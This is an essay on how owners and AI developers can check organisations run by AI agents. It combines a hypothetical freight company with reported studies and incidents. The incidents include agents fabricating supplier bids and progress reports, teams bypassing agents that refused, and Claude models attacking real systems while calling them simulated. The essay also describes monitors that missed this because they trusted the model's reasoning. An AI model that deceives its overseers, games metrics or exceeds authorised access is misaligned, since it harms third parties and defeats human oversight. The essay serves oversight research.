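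Profit may be no better a guide to honesty in stronger models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 set a record in a competitive version of Andon Labs' simulation, with an average closing balance of $11,182, while fabricating bids from suppliers. An owner who ranked the models by their balances would have put it first.

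Agents can also improve the figures themselves without falsifying them. *CoffeeBench* (2026) put six AI agents in charge of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, in which businesses sell to one another in a loop to raise revenue or net income without selling any more coffee to outside customers. Such trades need a willing partner, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. The sales in a loop really take place, so a revenue figure that includes them can be arithmetically correct. It could still mislead trustees who compare their company's revenue with a competitor's, especially if both companies use agents willing to make such trades.

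In most of these experiments, each business had one agent. The freight company has many, and Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that using many agents can make matters worse. They compared teams of agents with a single agent built on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks were to write business proposals, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits, in situations based on cases where American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were software tasks, one of which involved deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a tight budget.

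On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by how closely the work followed the developer's published principles. For Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher than the team's on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got perfect scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers left refusals out. An AI grader did most of the scoring. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source found the same gap, though their ratings agreed only moderately with the grader's.

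The study measured what the teams did and not what they reported, but the researchers' explanation is relevant to reporting. Agents that worked on one narrow part of a job lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole job. If an agent refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped e-mailing it and passed the work among themselves, so the agent that wrote the final version was less likely to refuse. A client who read that proposal might never learn that an agent had objected. In the same way, the two drivers' complaints could be missing from the freight company's reports because they never reached the agent that writes the reports.

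Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that some agents have also taken steps to evade oversight.

### From simulations to companies

The closest real counterpart to the freight company is HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed with AI agents. The agents reported progress to him on work that none of them had done. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its agents had hidden information or rejected their role as assistants. Misleading reports therefore also occur outside benchmarks, but one company and six incidents are too few to show how often.

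The experiments differ in how well they are likely to carry over to real work. Guo and colleagues' tasks resemble everyday work, since tools often break, files go missing, and nobody in the tasks encouraged the agents to lie. Users' complaints about agents that claimed to have done things they hadn't also suggest that the behavior occurs outside experiments. But the percentages only estimate what an agent does once it has failed, because every task was impossible by design. The share of all reports that are misleading also depends on how often agents fail. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

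The vending results probably depend more on the set-up. The agents had a single goal, no rules against misconduct, and simulated customers. A real company would have a complaints department, perhaps a lawyer, and customers who could warn other people. But it would also have more money at stake and more places to hide things. TechRepublic cautioned that Claude Opus 5's run didn't prove how the model would behave in a live business.

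Live tests have begun on a small scale. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines that the company installed in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with AI agents deciding what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. The AI developer Reflection is now testing its Beam model in the same way. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model runs a vending business in the cafeteria of the company's New York office, under spending caps and with human approval for bank transfers. The evaluators are recording any attempt to get around controls, gain more power than the business needs or deceive the people involved.

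Even with a clean result, the cafeteria would differ from the freight company in what people can check for themselves. Reflection's employees walk past the machine every day, so they can see whether the shelf is empty when the agent claims to have filled it, but the trustees can't see the state of the brakes.

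## How far do AI developers already judge their models on information the models supply?

AI developers can see far more of what their models do than the trustees can see of the freight company. They keep logs of test runs, including the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and they can go back to a point in a log and question the model. But there are too many logs for people to read, so developers use AI models to search them, grade them and flag the worrying ones. Some of these models are versions of the one under review.

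Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, encountered the limits of this method in the summer of 2026, when it found that Claude models had broken into the computer systems of real organizations during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find hidden information in a fictional network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic began checking its logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found three break-ins by the next day. The first public account was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), posted on 30 July.

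### What the search missed

In its July post, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs but didn't explain how. In September, the company published a much longer assessment and disclosed that the search had relied on an AI agent. The agent had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The transcripts included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January, three months before the earliest case the company had known about.

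The July figure was accurate, but it didn't show what the search had passed over. The three incidents were not the only ones. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) had complained that the company hadn't fully answered whether it could affirm that there were no others.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is fair evidence that it can catch incidents like those four, but weaker evidence about kinds of misconduct nobody thought to look for.

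Anthropic kept finding less severe cases. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a later report in which the company disclosed that agents had tried to get into or interfere with American government sites. One small model, told to perform example tasks on random web pages, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. These cases don't necessarily contradict the September result, which covered only incidents at least as severe as the four. But readers had to rely on Anthropic's judgment of which incidents were that severe.

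OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company's first search, and preparing files for METR revealed the gap in that search before METR had reported anything. Neither discovery came from the company's routine monitoring.

### What the models said they believed

In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet around it a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. It classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a fault in how the models themselves behave).

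The difference matters because a company should respond to an operational failure by sealing the test better and to an alignment failure by changing the model. The models' own account of what they believed had helped the company choose between the two, much as the reporting agent's answer about the supplier helped the trustee decide that nothing was wrong with "consolidated".

In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed, and that it had rushed to disclose the incidents. Its researchers had since run experiments on Mythos 5 and on an unreleased research model responsible for another of the break-ins.

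| Question | In the original setting | After the researchers changed the setting |
|---|---|---|
| How often did Mythos 5 treat evidence as a sign of the real internet? | About 1% during the run | 79% when separate copies saw each item alone |
| How often did the research model do so? | 31% while it was deliberating | 66% when a separate copy saw each item alone |
| How often did Mythos 5 acknowledge possible real harm? | 13% when asked normally | 27% when told that operators wouldn't read the answer |

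The separate copies show that Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence. During the run, it described 72 per cent of the same items as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

The copies had an advantage because they saw each item without the earlier part of the log, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusted its instructions had some reason to doubt the evidence, so not all of the gap is bias. Researchers also paused the log at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15 per cent. The instructions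 were the same throughout, so they can't explain this drop.

Summaries also affected the answers. The run was too long for the model's context window, so the system twice replaced the earlier part with a summary. After the first summary, acknowledgements of possible harm fell to almost none and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second, they rose to about 40 per cent. Someone who questioned the model only once would have heard a different account depending on which summary it was working from.

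The private answers are the clearest sign that the model's statements depended on something besides the evidence, since who hears the answer doesn't affect whether a computer is real. Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large. A model might also admit more in private simply because the question encourages a confession, so the private answer isn't necessarily the true one.

The models often contradicted themselves under further questioning. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called that a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2 per cent or less. The research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those 225 it continued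 the task anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated.

A follow-up question sometimes helped, though the trustee who asked about "consolidated" did not ask one. Claude Opus 4.7, the model behind another of the break-ins, knew that its target was a real company. When asked whether it was authorized to be there, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. Researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, and the model conceded every time that the authorization did not.

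Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. But a sincere source can be wrong, as the Canadian advisers were about their funds.

### Evidence that didn't depend on the model's word

The strongest evidence against the July explanation came from replaying the log. Researchers returned Mythos 5 to an earlier point in the run, changed what it saw, and let it continue. When they showed it stronger signs of a real network just before it committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. The share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45 per cent. If the model had gone ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have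 made it act less often.

When the log included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Replays also cast doubt on some of July's good news. The research model had stopped its attack after recognizing a real company, which Anthropic had cited as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It might have stopped later, but the original outcome now looked lucky.

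Replaying could help the trustees too. An outsider could rerun the freight agents' March decision without the competitor's lower price in the record and see whether they still dropped the brake inspection. If they kept it, the price probably caused the original decision, whatever reason the reporting agent gave. Nobody can do this with a human manager. But the outsider would need access to the agents and to a record they hadn't altered, and a replay can differ from the original event. In Anthropic's longer replays, a Claude model had to invent the outside systems' responses.

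The company also used interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation, one such tool produced descriptions suggesting the model registered the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

Anthropic wrote that in practice it most trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both misled the company in July. Replays and interpretability tools don't depend on the model describing itself honestly, but unfamiliar methods can also mislead, so the preference is understandable.

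AI models also did much of the scoring in these experiments. Staff designed the graders and read the outputs they flagged, but there were too many outputs to check them all. Anthropic has the most confidence in results that compare two conditions, because a consistent grading error affects both. If a grader missed one admission of harm in three, true rates of 20 and 40 per cent would be measured as about 13 and 27, and the second would still be double the first. The comparison becomes less reliable if the grader makes more mistakes in one condition than the other, for instance because the model's arguments are more persuasive there.

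### From the logs to a person

Anthropic found this weakness in one of its own monitors, which checks transcripts after the event for sabotage and reckless behaviour, starting with a review by a Claude model. When researchers tested it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the incident model's reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation and therefore permitted. When the researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent.

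Removing the reasoning doesn't work in every case. The research model's actions alone didn't raise an alarm, and the monitor would have caught the incident only because the model noted the harm in its reasoning. Reading every transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would probably have caught both incidents, but it would take more computation and raise more false alarms. Anthropic is working to make the monitor harder to influence, and it found that newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch this kind of behaviour reliably.

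A report that Anthropic released in September shows that people see very few of its agents' transcripts. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor examined each action before it took place, analysing more than a billion decisions that month and blocking over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system read the transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most urgent cases a week reached people.

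According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the system flags one or two in every thousand transcripts, so it must read between 50 and 100 million a week. A person therefore sees about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and about one in every one to two million transcripts overall. The freight company's reporting agent passed on sixty of 200,000 entries, or about one in 3,300.

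The 50 cases are weak evidence of what the system missed, because they all come from transcripts it flagged. If a monitor accepts a model's claim to be in a simulation, the transcript is never queued for review, and the reviewers see no sign that anything happened. The online monitor might still block the action.

### Claude rates Claude's share of the work

The same September report introduced an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level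 3 or above, and none was at level 5. By this measure, people closely direct less of Anthropic's research than they did in February, though AI does not yet run it.

Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and says in its own post that its models made the ratings. Claude therefore read records of work it had helped to do and judged how much of the credit was its own. Business Today reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method that would let other developers produce comparable figures.

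If Claude wrongly counted one in nine closely collaborative tasks as tasks it had led, and 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, Claude would really have led 18 per cent of the work, not 26. A steady error of that size could not explain the whole rise, because it would also have pushed February's figure above 1 per cent, unless close collaboration then made up less than 9 per cent of the work. The trend is therefore more believable than the 26 per cent figure, as long as the same rater applied the same rules in both months. If a newer version of Claude rated the August records, part of the change could come from the rater.

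It's also unclear which way the rating would be biased, since a high figure might impress investors but alarm regulators. The trustees' problem is simpler because the freight agents gain from every approval.

### Why developers rely on models anyway

People could not realistically review all this material themselves. Spending fifteen minutes on each of the 100,000 transcripts flagged in a week would take 25,000 hours, a full week's work for more than 600 people. Fifteen minutes is optimistic, because the runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In the wider search, one person would have needed about 4,000 working years to spend a minute on each of the 481 million transcripts. Without AI models, Anthropic would have had to read a small sample and might well have missed all four incidents.

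AI reviewers are also consistent in a way that people are not. Researchers could ask Mythos 5 the same question at many points in one run without the model remembering that it had already answered, whereas a human witness asked fifty times would start to prepare for the question.

People also fail to report what they notice. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, which Casar's letter cites, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed unauthorized communication between models in late May. Nobody escalated it, and the attack came in July. A monitor that sent all such observations to the right person would have been more useful than a careful human reader who didn't pass them on.

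Staff who judge a model by working with it can also endorse the wrong one. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded it for accepting failure. It left those tasks out of the second version's training and penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misconduct. The employees were right that the model was more pleasant to use, but that was little evidence of how it would behave when a task couldn't be done.

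The best argument for Anthropic's practice may be that it published the results. Its admission that one monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident identifies a failure that someone can fix. That makes the admission much more useful than the company's general warning that AI graders have limits, which a careless developer could print just as easily. The company also released the transcript of that run, so outsiders can dispute its interpretation.

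### What outsiders have been able to check

Most of the evidence remains inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests of models can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that this requires evidence from within the developers. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that such evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, which makes developers difficult to compare. OpenAI published a full technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August and, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, an update on its efforts to automate research in September.

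Anthropic had assured Casar that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. He objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs. Later tests mostly supported the claim, since filters on the released models would have blocked all three original incidents, but Anthropic ran those tests itself.

METR has seen more than Congress has. Anthropic agreed to at least eight weeks of investigation into the incidents. METR is allowed to read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

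METR had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) published its review of the text it first received alongside an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and advised readers to use the original. Readers can compare the two to see how the criticism changed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the risk report relied heavily on evidence that wasn't public, including internal tests and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and tried to mark which of its own conclusions depended on confidential answers.

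In November, METR reported on the pace of Anthropic's research after studying internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI was responsible for much of the difference, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it free use of their models.

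That report is broadly consistent with the index but doesn't verify it. METR estimated how fast the models were improving, while the index rates who did the work, so even a large speed-up wouldn't show that AI led 26 per cent of a company's tasks. METR's estimate is also uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

Readers can't fully check METR's work either. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's warning that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, but accepted that the redactions made its work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying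 the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster.

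## What would make the endorsement informative again?

An endorsement becomes evidence again when the principals have information that depends on how the organization behaved and that the organization did not control. Information that meets only one of these conditions does not help. The freight company does not control the public price of diesel, but that price would be the same whether or not the agents had dropped the brake inspection. The online dashboard changes with the company's conduct, but the agents fill it in.

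The insurer's file on the company's accidents meets both conditions. Trucks with worn brakes crash more often, and the insurer writes up each claim itself. The file is still weak evidence, because crashes are rare and a drifted company could easily go a year without one. Roadside inspections by transport officials are better evidence, since an inspector can find a worn pad before it causes a crash. A trustee could learn more by picking ten trucks herself and having a mechanic take the wheels off, as long as the agents didn't know which ten she would pick.

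Suppose the trustees instead give the whole record to a second copy of the reporting agent's model and ask it to write its own two pages. The copy might well mention the fourteen worn sets if the first agent left them out because of something in its history, such as the trustees' impatience with the autumn report. But if training taught the model to treat brake defects as clutter, both copies will omit them, and the trustees may mistake the agreement for confirmation. A model from another developer may not share the habit, but the proof about identical records shows that it still couldn't tell whether the garage that signs the brake certificates had changed hands.

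The missing information can come from a program instead of a person. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 referenced a work that doesn't exist. A program can find such references by searching the published literature, which the paper's author doesn't control.

### Random checks, and who holds the list

A small random sample can reveal a lot about a large record. Suppose an outsider draws 150 entries and checks each one against something the company doesn't control, for instance by telephoning the mechanic or looking at the truck. If 2 per cent of entries show drift, the chance that all 150 draws miss it is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 per cent, so the outsider has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. The total number of entries hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

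| Share of entries that show drift | Chance that 150 random entries include one | Chance that 300 random entries include one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 53% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 26% |

The table assumes that the outsider recognises drift whenever it appears in the sample. If he recognises only half the cases, a 2 per cent drift rate is in effect 1 per cent, so he needs about 300 entries instead of 150.

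A clean sample can be strong evidence. Suppose the trustees think there is an 80 per cent chance that the company is faithful, and that a faithful company would have no such entries. If 2 per cent of a drifted company's entries would be of this kind, a sample of 150 clean entries raises the trustees' estimate to nearly 99 per cent.

The calculation depends on the outsider drawing from all the entries. If he asks the agents for a list and they leave out the entries that show drift, he will never find any of them, whether he draws 150 or 15,000. The agents might do this unintentionally, for example by keeping routine inspections in one file and the mechanics' findings in another called "workshop notes", then sending him only the first when he asks for inspections.

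The trustees need a list that someone outside the company holds, or at least one to compare with the company's. Toll operators record which trucks passed and when, the fuel-card company records where they filled up, and the bank records whom the company paid. A truck that went through a toll gate at 6.10 in the morning must have left a depot, so comparing the lists would reveal a missing departure record. The outsider should also obtain the list before anyone knows which entries he will draw, and should draw them by a method that the agents can't predict.

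Random checks often miss rare events. The depots carried out about 9,000 brake inspections last year and found fourteen worn sets. An outsider who read 150 of those inspections at random would have about a one in five chance of seeing any of the fourteen, and he would have to read about 1,700 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If he drew 150 entries from the 800,000 that the company produces in a year, his chance would be about one in 400. Someone therefore has to tell him that brakes are worth a separate look, and it should be someone other than the reporting agent, such as the retired mechanic.

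The trustees also have to decide how often to check. Li and colleagues offer a formula for long tasks in which one mistake can lead to another. If each step is correct with probability p, provided that the earlier steps were, a run of L steps is entirely correct with a probability of at least p to the power of L. When steps are 95 per cent reliable, a run of thirteen has a 51 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and a run of fourteen has less than 50. A principal who wants at least an even chance should therefore check every thirteen steps, and one who wants a 90 per cent chance should check every two. The formula needs a value of p measured against an outside reference, which the trustees don't have. Li and colleagues also recommend a check before any step that people can't undo. That advice doesn't require p, and it matters here because the trustees can restore an inspection in a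 day but can't undo a crash.

### Who picks and pays the checker

A checker can be unreliable if the organization he checks chooses and pays him. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly pollution audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hires its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules look strict. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports.

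Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when plants no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Under the existing system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

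The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
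- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the repeat measurement was above it. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they were probably less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a fall of about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, where the plant wasn't their customer.

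About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also had lower pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. The regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor with a higher fee and no repeat measurements could take the money and still be lenient, and one who hoped the plant would rehire him would have a reason to be lenient even if someone repeated his readings. They also caution that the result may not carry over to other industries or countries. The new system didn't get more plants to file reports. About three in ten filed none in a given year under either system, some because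 they claimed to be exempt, and the regulator had no definitive list of which plants had to file.

The freight company's trustees could copy most of this cheaply by choosing a garage by lot, paying it from the trust's own account, and having a second garage re-examine one truck in five. But re-examination would be less useful here than it is for pollution, which can still be measured ten days later. If nobody carried out the depot inspection in April, the garages could tell the trustees about the brakes today but not what the mechanics would have found then.

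The trustees could also plant something for the agents to report. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman (2012), in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. The trustees might have a mechanic record worn pads on ten parked trucks. If the next reports mentioned three of them, the trustees could estimate how much their briefings leave out, which they couldn't do from ordinary reports alone. Capable agents might recognise a planted defect, though, and treat it differently from a real one.

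### Advisers who want opposite things

A biased source is useful if another source with the opposite bias can correct it. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) worked out when this happens in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. In their model, advisers can withhold facts but can't state false ones, as in Milgrom's earlier work on missing figures. A sceptical decision-maker can do well with a single adviser if she knows what he wants and what he might be hiding, and a less shrewd one can do equally well if her advisers want different things.

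Suppose one adviser wants to end the brake inspection and another, chosen by the drivers, wants to keep it. If the first leaves out the fourteen worn sets, the second will mention them, and if the second leaves out the supplier's six-monthly check, the first will mention it. The trustees then only have to understand what they hear, without guessing what is missing.

The conditions are demanding, however. Whenever the trustees are about to make a wrong decision, at least one adviser must prefer the right one and have the facts that would change the trustees' minds. If both advisers would benefit from a larger maintenance budget, both might fail to mention a cheap brake sensor that would make the inspection unnecessary. If both know only what is in the company's record, neither can tell the trustees that the garage has a new owner. The trustees must also be able to check what the advisers tell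 them, because otherwise either adviser could invent facts.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why opposed advisers may also be needed to find the facts. In a simplified example, the trustees could cut the inspection, extend it or leave it alone. An investigator can search for evidence in favour of cutting and for evidence in favour of extending. Each search costs $1,000 of work and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If he finds evidence on both sides or on neither, the trustees leave the inspection alone. They can't see how hard he looked, so they pay him only if his evidence leads to a change.

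If he plans one search, he has a 40 per cent chance of the fee. If he plans both, his chance rises only to 48 per cent, because evidence for one side can cancel evidence for the other. The second search adds 8 percentage points to his chance and costs $1,000, so he won't do it for a fee below $12,500. At that fee he collects $6,000 on average for $2,000 of work. If each search had more than a 50 per cent chance of success, the second would lower his chance of being paid, and no fee of this kind would persuade him to do it.

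Suppose the trustees hire two investigators and pay each only if the decision goes her way. Each has a 24 per cent chance of winning, so a fee of about $4,200 covers her $1,000 search. The trustees pay about $2,000 on average for both searches. But each investigator would rather hide whatever hurts her own side, so the trustees depend on the other to find it.

An AI agent can search with little effort but still lack a motive to do so. If its training rewards approved reports, it gains nothing by looking for facts that might get its own report rejected. The trustees could ask for a second agent whose developer had rewarded it for finding real faults in the first agent's reports, though they would have to take the developer's word for that.

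### One AI adviser or two

AI researchers have tested this idea in debates, where two AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers usually compare these debates with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

Early results were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people arguments and counter-arguments for a right and a wrong answer. These readers did about as well as people who saw no arguments. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using longer exchanges between human debaters who could read a story that the judge couldn't. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing one adviser.

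In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help and 88 per cent after a debate. Weaker AI judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. This is encouraging, because a single adviser is more dangerous when it is more persuasive. But a program had checked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story, so the judges had some information that neither debater controlled.

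In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using only AI judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the adviser's answer at random. They also did better with debate than with no help when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. When the debaters had no extra information, as in mathematics and logic questions, the results were mixed. Stronger debaters helped the judges, but less than in earlier studies.

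Later experiments with people have also had mixed results. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with different views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10 per cent compared with a single adviser. People who already held mainstream views gained about 15 per cent, and sceptics about 5. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias*, told people that an AI system was usually but not always right. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. They also re-examined earlier, more hopeful results and concluded that the human judges had probably known things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

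Debate would help the trustees most when the dispute is about something in the record that both debaters can quote and a program can verify. One debater could cite the fourteen worn sets and the other the supplier's schedule. Debate would help much less with a claim like the reporting agent's, that a duplicate inspection was bound to find about fourteen, because no quotation can settle it. None of these experiments let a debater write the story before quoting from it, which is roughly what an AI-run organization does with its record.

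### Re-running the agents

An outsider who replays the agents' March decision without the competitor's lower price should do so many times, because the agents may decide differently from one run to the next. If they drop the brake inspection in 90 of 100 runs with the price in the record and in 30 of 100 without it, the price made them more likely to drop it.

He needs both a record that the agents haven't altered and the exact model that made the decision. The trustees probably rent that model from a developer, who may have withdrawn it since. He can also change only what is in the record. If the agents dropped the inspection because of a habit from training, they would drop it 90 times out of 100 whether or not he changed the price. He would then know that the price wasn't the reason, but he wouldn't know what was.

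An agent may also notice that it is in a replay and behave better than it did in March. Repeating the replay doesn't solve this, because the agent could notice every time.

The outsider could also question copies of the agent that haven't seen the rest of the record. Anthropic's researchers used this method to learn that Claude Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet that it had explained away during its attack. The freight company's outsider might show fresh copies only the fourteen worn sets, the supplier's schedule and the drivers' letters, and ask whether to end the inspection. If nearly all of them advised keeping it, something in the original agent's context, such as the pressure for savings, had probably swayed the decision.

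But context can also contain good reasons. For example, a fresh copy wouldn't know that the supplier had just started checking brakes every month unless the outsider told it, and he might not know himself. Copies of one model also share its blind spots.

### When the checkers are AI systems too

AI systems will probably draw the samples, compare the toll records and read the replays, since few family trusts could afford to pay people to do it. A sceptic might object that the trustees will then only move their trust from one set of agents to another.

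The independence condition depends on what the checker has access to and whether the company controls it, not on what kind of thing the checker is. A simple program that compares toll records with departure records gives the trustees more evidence than an expert who reads only the spring report. Li and colleagues accept that validated checks can be automatic. They cite AI control experiments in which oversight by a weaker but trusted model and a small number of human audits made a stronger, untrusted model safer.

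Adding a person does not always improve a check. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. People sometimes miss the AI system's errors and sometimes change its correct answers to wrong ones. For example, a trustee who overrules a reliable brake sensor on a hunch makes the check worse.

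The sceptic is right that somebody has to test the checker on cases where the answer is already known. The planted brake pads would provide such a test for either a program or an agent. Someone other than the company's agents should also choose the checker, because the agents might pick one that has never objected to anything.

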